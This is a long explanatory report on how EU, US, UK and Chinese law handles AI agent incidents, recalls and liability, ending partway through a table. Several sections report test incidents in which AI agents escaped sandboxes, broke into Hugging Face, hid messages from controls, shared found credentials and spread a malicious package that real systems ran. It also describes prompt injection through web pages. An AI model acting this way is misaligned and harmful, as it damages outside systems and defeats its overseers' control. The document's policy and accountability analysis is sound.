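The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report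 to national authorities. The Commission has published draft guidance and a form for these reports, but the duty will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
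- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A break-in that steals a few files does not clearly fit any of them. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills this gap by listing serious cybersecurity breaches separately, with a five-day reporting deadline.

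California's definition is narrower. Its law requires a report on a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
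- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
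| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National authority |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | 4 hours at most for most operators | Provincial internet regulator |

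The Hugging Face break-in may fall outside California's definitions. Nobody was hurt, so the first and third categories don't apply, and the damage was far below the threshold for the second. The fourth might apply, because the agents hid messages and got around controls, but a company could argue that they weren't deceiving anyone. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover OpenAI's incidents.

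OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no report on RubyGems. Sources conflict on whether it reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, quotes another spokesperson confirming that a report had arrived, while Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. Euronews (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

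A narrow definition is easier to apply and limits the number of trivial reports. But regulators can learn from harmless failures before similar ones cause damage, as aviation authorities do from near misses. If the AI Office had received a short report in May about agents leaving messages on a server, it could have asked other companies to check their own tests. Anthropic ran such a check in July and found its incidents within two days. A sensible rule might require a full report when an agent causes harm, and a one-page notice when an agent enters any outside system without permission, even if it does no harm.

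Most consumer agents fall outside all four rules unless something goes badly wrong. If the Lyon agent's provider leaked 10,000 passport scans, the most relevant duty would be the GDPR's, which normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in an agent installed on people's phones, the Cyber Resilience Act would require an early warning within 24 hours. Neither duty applies when an agent only buys the wrong tickets.

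### China's warnings about OpenClaw

China's Implementation Opinions call for monitoring AI agents but create no duty to report incidents. Point 10, as translated by Geopolitechs, calls for regular mechanisms to identify risks, give early warning and intervene, and for people and software together to intercept or block harmful actions. Point 12 also calls for professional services to monitor agents. The document does not specify who must monitor, what counts as an incident or how soon anyone must act.

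The binding duties come from older law. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had four hours to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. The deadline is so short that the first report will often be little more than a guess. This suits a regulator that wants to contain an attack, but an agent's gradual misbehaviour may never be severe enough to require a report.

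Chinese officials had already publicly warned about OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that became very popular in early 2026. Users run it on their own computers and give it tasks through chat apps. It can read files, send emails and run commands, so a badly configured copy may give a stranger control of the computer.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned on 5 February that its monitoring had found copies with weak security settings. It told organisations to check whether their copies were reachable from the internet and to strengthen login and access controls, but it didn't ban the software. On 10 March the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, issued a second warning, which listed four dangers:

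- prompt injection
- misunderstood instructions that lead the agent to delete emails or important business data
- malicious add-ons
- flaws in the software itself

CNCERT advised users to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, avoid storing passwords in readable form, install add-ons only from trusted sources and turn off their automatic updates. Turning off updates protects users if an attacker takes over an add-on, but it also means they have to install fixes by hand.

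Bloomberg reported the same week that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Meanwhile, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was proposing subsidies for businesses that build on it. Both policies can make sense, since a start-up experimenting on a spare laptop risks much less than a bank.

Officials can issue a warning quickly, without finding that anyone broke the law. They could do little more about private users, because OpenClaw has no manufacturer in China that they could order to recall it. But a warning mostly reaches people who already follow security news, and who probably don't have the least secure settings.

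### Questions from Brussels and subpoenas in Washington

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, which would include the largest developers. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a corrective measure or supplying incomplete information.

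Soares reported in September that the Commission had sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

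Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. The Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the Act.

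Even a successful case might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He thinks regulators should concentrate on preventing the next incident, perhaps by restricting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problems. This would address the cause more directly than a fine, but officials would need the technical knowledge to check that the model was offline.

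The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing the two companies in an inquiry that began in the summer. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

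A deception case would depend on what a company told its customers. If it had advertised that its tests were sealed off from the internet, for example, the FTC could argue that this was false and that it mattered to buyers. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. That would be difficult here, because the known victims were organisations whose computers the agents entered, rather than people who had bought the products. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally obtains an order about future conduct and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

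California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from large developers for each violation of the state's frontier AI law, which also bans misleading statements about compliance. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Alabama opened an investigation after the summer's incidents, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

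Members of Congress from both parties have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). This power would work faster than a subpoena, but officials could do great damage if they wrongly used it on a model that hospitals and power companies rely on.

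### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic may have a weakness, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested whether the Act covers such tests.

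The companies can make a strong argument from the text that the Act's duties don't cover internal models. Besides Article 2(8), the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duties in Article 55 apply to a "provider", meaning someone who puts a model on the market, and OpenAI describes the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in as internal-only. Similarly, if a prototype kettle starts a factory fire, the fire service and perhaps the police investigate, but the maker hasn't sold anyone an unsafe kettle. Other laws still apply to internal models, since hacking is a crime and data protection law doesn't depend on whether a model is on sale.

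Another argument for the exemption is that if every bad result could lead to a fine, a company might test less or avoid reviewing old transcripts. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to do such a review. Companies run these tests to find dangerous abilities before customers get the model, and they remove safeguards because the safeguards could hide those abilities.

The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if no duty applied until release. This reading fits the Commission's position that the duties begin with the model's large pre-training run. Its guidelines also treat later versions from the same run as one model, so an internal version of a model already on sale may be covered. People familiar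 with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent inside Hugging Face's servers was in the real world, but that is a weaker reason to deny the exemption than it looks. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system, and nobody planned these break-ins.

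The Commission's position is strongest when the model is already on the market or shares a pre-training run with one that is. Opus 4.7 is a commercial model, and OpenAI doesn't describe GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face incident, as internal-only. The Commission's position is weakest for a completely new research model that the company never means to sell, because the wording then favours the company, even though such a model can do just as much damage. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question under the present text.

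Legislators could settle the question sooner by making the reporting duty depend on where the agent acts. Tests would stay exempt while the agent remained inside the sandbox. If it entered an outside system without permission, its developer would have to stop the test, tell the victim and report to the AI Office. Companies could still run dangerous tests without prior approval, but they would have a good reason to check first that the sandbox could contain the agent.

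### What recalling an agent could mean

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply. China's Implementation Opinions mention "product recalls" in sensitive sectors without describing one. For software, regulators and providers have at least four options.

**Disabling a function**, such as payments, does the least damage to users. It works when the faulty function is easy to separate from the rest. If an agent misjudges which emails are private, the provider can't switch off that judgement alone and would have to cut the agent's access to the mailbox.

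Restoring an earlier version is a good remedy when an update caused the fault. It is quick if the provider has kept the old model and settings, but it also brings back any security holes that the update closed. Suppose the new version harms 40 users a day and attackers can use a flaw in the old one to harm 15. Restoring the old version reduces the number of users harmed by 25 a day, whereas disabling the function that both faults depend on might prevent all the harm. Restoring the old model also doesn't erase the agent's memory, so if a malicious web page has planted an instruction in the agent's saved notes, the restored version will still read it.

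People other than the provider can revoke an agent's permissions, which is an advantage if the provider is slow or bankrupt. A bank can cancel the agent's payment token, and a registrar can suspend its identity. But they can revoke only the permissions they know about. OpenAI cancelled its agents' improper credentials on the internal server when it rebuilt the server on 8 July. Two days later, an agent found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the other agents.

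Withdrawing the whole model is the most drastic measure. OpenAI did this with the main model in the Hugging Face incident by quarantining its weights, which stops anyone from using the model but keeps it available to investigators. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before disclosing that incident, OpenAI described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's existing tests had missed these failures, which it then used to build new tests.

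Pausing an internal model mostly inconveniences the company's own staff. If a regulator suddenly had a popular commercial model withdrawn, thousands of other companies' agents would stop working, including many that had never caused problems. Unless the danger was immediate, the regulator would therefore need a plan for customers before ordering the withdrawal, such as a fixed period for switching to another model.

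A quick repair can destroy evidence that investigators need. When OpenAI rebuilt its server, it also wiped the agents' messages. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident. The best practice is to stop the agent, copy its logs, memory and model version, and then repair it. Outside investigators can also help. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's.

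### Copies and actions out of reach

Waymo can update its whole fleet, but OpenClaw's developers can only publish a corrected version and leave each user to decide whether to install it. If a million people use such an agent and 90% install the fix, 100,000 copies still have the fault. Some users will have changed the code so much that the fix no longer works.

Authorities can still make these copies less useful. Many copies depend on a commercial cloud model, whose provider can refuse their requests. Code-sharing sites can remove the faulty version, and banks can block its payments. None of this stops a user who has downloaded a model's weights and runs everything at home. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed an open model in July 2025 for further safety tests, he said a company can't take back weights once it has released them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of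 Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). For such models, checks before release have to provide most of the protection that a recall provides for other products.

Recalling an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done. During one of Anthropic's tests, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's login details to get further into its systems. Deleting the package or the model at that point wouldn't have changed those login details.

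The damage also spreads to people who have never heard of the agent. If the Lyon agent sends the clinic's letter to a hotel, the hotel may forward it, back it up and index it for search, and the provider can't reach any of those copies. If the provider has kept good logs, it can at least find out where the letter went, tell the traveller and ask the hotel to delete it. A recall order for an agent should therefore require the provider to trace the agent's recent actions, warn everyone affected, and cancel or reverse whatever it still can.

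## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Liability law determines who can claim money when an agent causes harm, and from whom. By 9 December 2026, EU member states must have new laws under which makers of software, including AI agents, pay for some kinds of harm even if they weren't careless. These laws won't cover money spent on the wrong thing, which is the harm that an agent that shops or books travel is most likely to cause.

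### What a claimant must prove

A person who has lost something because of an agent may have several claims at once, and each requires different proof.

Negligence is the main form of fault-based liability. The claimant must show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the damage. A provider's carelessness is hard to prove because even a thoroughly tested agent may occasionally wipe a disk. English and German courts also rarely award damages for negligence to someone who has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, though French courts are more willing to do so.

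Under strict product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Contract law helps customers who have lost only money. They must show that the agent didn't do what the contract promised and that this caused their loss. But a bystander usually can't sue under someone else's contract, and the provider normally writes the terms.

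Consumer law also gives customers rights that a trader can't remove, and some of these require almost no proof. For example, a customer who cancels an online order within 14 days doesn't have to give a reason.

| Claim | What the claimant proves | Who pays | Covers lost money alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, damage, causal link | Whoever was careless | Rarely in England and Germany |
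| Strict product liability | Defect, damage, causal link | The maker, and sometimes the importer or seller | No |
| Contract | Broken promise, loss | The other party to the contract | Yes, within the contract's limits |
| Right to cancel | An order of the right kind, cancelled in time | The seller | Yes, the price |

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

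Agents supplied free of charge are covered if a company supplies them as part of its business. Open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

The Directive partly solves the problem of the Lyon booking, where any of several firms might have caused the error. If a faulty general-purpose model makes an agent defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent's provider or the model's developer. The two companies can then dispute how to divide it. A deployer such as the haulage company isn't normally liable as a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent and then puts it into service or supplies it to others.

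In the Council of the EU's text, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it can learn after release. Three points in the Directive's introduction matter particularly for agents:

- A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
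- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line reading "this agent can make mistakes" won't protect the provider.
- Foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A provider would therefore struggle to blame a user who approved a request without reading it.

Courts will find it harder to judge rare failures. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files once in every 100,000 tasks, while careful human assistants do so once in every 20,000. The provider can argue that the agent is five times as reliable as a person, and that nobody was entitled to expect more. The owner of the files can reply that people expect a program not to delete what they told it to keep. The owner probably has the better argument, because a court must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

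### Updates, attackers and proof

A maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence doesn't apply to software that the maker still controls, which includes software it can update. The provider of a typical agent is therefore liable for a harmful update, and for failing to supply a security fix that the agent needed to stay safe. A court may reduce the compensation if the user ignored a fix that would have prevented the damage.

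If an agent was defective because a hidden instruction on a web page could easily take it over (prompt injection), the provider owes the victim full compensation, even though an attacker also contributed to the harm. The provider could still argue that its agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect, since no agent resists every attack. It could also try the "development risk" defence, which applies when even the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. That defence should fail for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years.

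The Directive makes a defect easier to prove in several ways:

1. Once the claimant has made the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, in a form that people can understand.
2. If the provider doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
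4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The provider can challenge each presumption. Even so, the fourth rule is a large change in a country like Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case difficult.

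The Directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own, so a driver can't use the Directive if an agent unfairly rejects their job application. Companies can't use it either, because only natural persons can claim.

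### How far member states have got

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country will have its law ready by the 9 December deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but as of 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

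Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania among the countries that had published draft laws to implement the directive as of June. Arthur Cox's undated briefing *Evolving Product Liability and Safety Landscape* reported that Ireland had not yet published one.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the Directive mostly forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the draft laws differ on the development risk defence, compensation for non-material harm, and disclosure of evidence. Countries may vary the first two within limits, so compensation for distress, for example, depends on national law.

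If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, a victim there can't rely on it directly in a claim against a company. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the provider.

The old rules still cover products already on the market, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification after the deadline may bring an older product under the new law. Whether replacing an agent's model counts as "substantial" therefore affects compensation as well as testing. It also affects how long the maker remains liable, because claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

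### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a claimant had proved fault, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

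Under the proposal, national law would have decided which kinds of damage counted. The proposal would therefore have covered some harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, but it would have done little for claimants under German law who had lost only money.

The summer's break-ins renewed interest in the idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, and that parts of it don't apply yet. The centre-right isn't completely united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, named the German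 conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law, in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The Hugging Face case shows two such gaps. Hugging Face is a company, so it can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. Even an individual whose files the agents had destroyed might lose a claim, because a maker isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service. Kokalari's answer addresses neither gap, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives victims no right to compensation.

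### Autonomy as an excuse

UK regulators have rejected the argument that a company isn't liable when its agent made its own decision. According to a summary by the Digital Watch Observatory, the DRCF warned in its March paper that no UK regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence, and that an organisation has the same duty to obey the law however autonomous its agent is. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026 also covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

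The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four regulators, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a firm is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. If the agent handles refunds, for example, the firm must set it up to respect customers' legal rights, have an experienced person review its decisions regularly, and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

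The guidance mainly concerns firms that use agents to deal with their customers, but one example is close to a personal shopping agent. If a comparison service uses an agent to find the cheapest deals, the results must be accurate and match what the customer asked for.

A California statute applies a similar principle to civil claims. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

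Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, compared agents to tools at a Reuters event on 25 September, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). He said he would resist describing agents as actors with wills of their own. In cases where companies had reported systems acting beyond human control, he said, audit trails later showed that the systems had carried out someone's instructions. His remarks aren't a rule, but they suggest how the agency might approach its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

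The comparison is useful against companies that blame their software, but it helps less when an agent has instructions from several sources. For example, a user asks for a camera, the provider has already instructed the agent to prefer certain shops, and a web page contains an instruction to buy the most expensive lens. All three instructions influenced the purchase, and the law still has to divide the loss.

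Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, wants duties to follow actual control. He is concerned with cybersecurity rather than compensation, but such duties also affect liability, because a company that neglects a legal duty is easier to find at fault. He argues that developers shouldn't avoid responsibility by claiming that technology is neutral or that today's methods are limited. Under his proposal, providers would have to tell users in plain words what a permission does and what could go wrong. They would also keep logs and audit agents' behaviour, to make it easier to prove who caused the damage.

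This fits agents better than putting every duty on the developer, who can't stop a user from giving an agent access to everything. But it is easy to exaggerate how much control users have when the setting to switch off a permission is buried several menus deep. If courts held those users partly responsible, providers would benefit from making their settings confusing. Zhao's plain-language warnings would help, though research on phone permissions suggests that most people wouldn't read them.

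### One shopping agent, three accidents

Suppose Anna, who lives in Cologne, pays €10 a month for a shopping agent that came out after the new German law took effect. It can use her card and open the files on her laptop. She doesn't use any of those files for work.

Anna asks for a camera that fits her old lenses, and the agent spends €2,000 on one that doesn't. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her loss because it is purely financial. She should first cancel the order. An online shop must then refund the price and standard delivery, though Anna may have to pay to return the camera. She has no right to cancel if she bought from a private seller or if the shop made the item to her specifications.

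Anna might also argue that she never agreed to the purchase. Under EU law, an online shop must make sure a consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a summary of a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a Brussels think tank, notes that it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for a consumer. Busch also finds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the shop.

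If the shop doesn't have to take the camera back, Anna can claim from the agent's provider for breach of contract. Under German law, once she proves the breach, the provider must show that it wasn't at fault. She could recover the €2,000 minus what she gets for selling the camera.

In the UK, she would have a similar right to cancel. Her claim against the provider would depend on whether the agent matched its description or the provider used reasonable care and skill.

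Suppose the agent deletes Anna's family photographs to make room for a download. The Directive applies here, so she doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a specialist recovers the files for €600, the provider owes her €600. If she has a free backup, she has no financial loss, so the provider owes her nothing. If the photographs can't be recovered, she may still get very little, because family photographs have almost no market value and, under German law, there is generally no compensation for sentimental value.

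If the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, she would need data protection law, which does allow compensation for distress.

UK product liability law, which dates from 1987, covers goods and electricity. It probably doesn't cover an agent that Anna downloads or uses online, and lost data is unlikely to count as property damage. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a supplier must repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content it supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it. This would cover Anna's €600, but only if she can show that reasonable care would have saved the files.

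Anna asks an AI agent to buy a replacement charger for her electric bicycle. The agent buys one, the battery catches fire, and her 15-year-old son is burned.

If the charger itself was faulty, its maker is strictly liable in Germany and the UK, and so is the importer if the charger came from abroad. The agent's provider probably isn't, since the agent bought what Anna asked for.

The case is harder if the charger worked properly but had the wrong voltage. Its maker has done nothing wrong, so the son needs a claim against the agent's provider. In Germany, he can argue that an agent advertised as finding parts that fit is defective when it buys a dangerous one. The provider will probably answer that the agent only passed on information, which isn't a product under the Directive. That argument would be reasonable for a chatbot that named a charger, but it is weaker for software that chose and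 ordered one. The provider might also blame Anna for not checking the label, but her mistake wouldn't normally reduce her son's compensation because she is a third party to his claim.

In the UK, the son would probably have to prove that the agent's provider was negligent, because he had no contract with the provider and the agent probably isn't a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

| Accident | Germany, under the new law | UK |
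|---|---|---|
| €2,000 on the wrong item | Refund from the shop; otherwise a contract claim against the agent's provider | Much the same |
| Deleted photographs | Recovery costs from the provider, without proof of carelessness | Repair or compensation from the provider, if reasonable care would have prevented the loss |
| Faulty charger | Charger's maker or importer, without proof of carelessness | The same |
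| Wrong charger | Agent's provider, if the agent was defective | Agent's provider, probably only if it was negligent |

### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

Companies can't use their terms to limit what they owe an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. The Directive doesn't cover lost money, so companies have much more freedom to limit their liability for it. If the agent's terms limited the provider's liability to a year's fees, Anna would get at most €120 of her €2,000. She could challenge the limit under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, but she would have to dispute it with the provider first, and perhaps go to court. UK law is stricter. A trader that supplies a service to a consumer can't limit its liability for careless work to less than the price of the service, and any higher limit must still be fair.

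JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The bank has a reasonable case, because it can't tell whether Anna or her agent typed the password, and it neither chose nor tested the agent. US law partly supports the bank. Federal rules limit customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank's terms can't remove that protection. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if it comes from someone the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person. How this applies to software isn't settled.

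In the EU, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer normally loses at most €50. The bank could refuse if the customer had been grossly negligent, and would probably argue that giving an agent a password qualifies. Customers are much safer using a separate payment token with its own limit, because they plainly didn't authorise any payment above that limit.

Financial regulation may give UK customers an easier remedy. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, payments or investments for consumers. The FCA published its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Customers of regulated firms can usually take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, which is much more practical than suing over €2,000.

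### Whether liability can replace safety rules

Some people prefer strong liability to detailed safety rules. A company that expects to pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to prevent it, and it knows far more about the agent than any official. Liability also applies to every kind of agent without needing a list of high-risk uses, and it doesn't delay security fixes while experts assess them.

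The economist Steven Shavell examined this choice in 1984. He found that liability works worse when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. Both problems affect agents. Suppose preventing a fault costs *c*, the fault would cause total harm *H*, and the company expects to compensate a share *q* of it. A company that considers only its own costs will prevent the fault if

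*c* < *q* × *H*.

Suppose a fault makes an agent overspend by €40 for each of 50,000 customers. Fixing it would cost the company €300,000 and save customers €2 million. If only 5% of customers get their money back, the company expects to pay €100,000 and leaves the fault alone. It has a reason to fix the fault only if it expects to repay more than 15% of the losses. Few people will sue over €40, and many won't notice the loss. EU law allows consumer organisations to bring group lawsuits, which can considerably raise the share a company repays.

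A company may also be too small to pay. If a start-up with €5 million causes €50 million of damage, its victims recover at most a tenth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would help. The UK uses it for self-driving cars: the insurer pays the injured person first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Insurance for an office agent would be much harder to price, because nobody has long records of the damage such agents cause.

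When several agents work together, a victim may not know whom to sue. UK regulators, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, warn that greater autonomy and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". The EU's easier rules of proof help only after the victim has found a plausible defendant.

The Product Liability Directive also depends on the safety rules that liability is supposed to replace. One of the easiest ways to prove a defect is to show that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement, which is impossible if no such requirement exists. If an attacker used a prompt injection to delete Anna's photographs in 2028, she could point to the security duties in the Cyber Resilience Act. If the agent deleted them without an attack, that law would probably not help her, and the AI Act has few requirements for an agent that isn't high-risk.

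Liability could therefore replace some detailed rules, such as those on how many test bookings a provider must run, but it could not replace a duty to keep logs. Under the Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks the logging that the law requires. The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, so Anna's provider would not have to record why its agent bought the wrong charger. If it kept no record, her son would have to prove the defect without one.

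## What industry self-regulation adds

Self-regulation means rules that companies or their industry bodies write and apply voluntarily. It could fill some gaps in the law, such as the lack of a requirement to keep logs for ordinary agents. China is counting on it for office and entertainment agents. Companies in China and elsewhere made many promises to regulate themselves in 2026. The evidence so far suggests that they readily follow rules that help them sell a product but are much slower to follow rules that mainly protect other people.

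### Who writes the rules and what a breach costs

The forms of self-regulation differ most in what a company loses by breaking them.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Companies, often with officials | Often nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Platform rules | The platform's owner | The platform's owner | Access to the platform |
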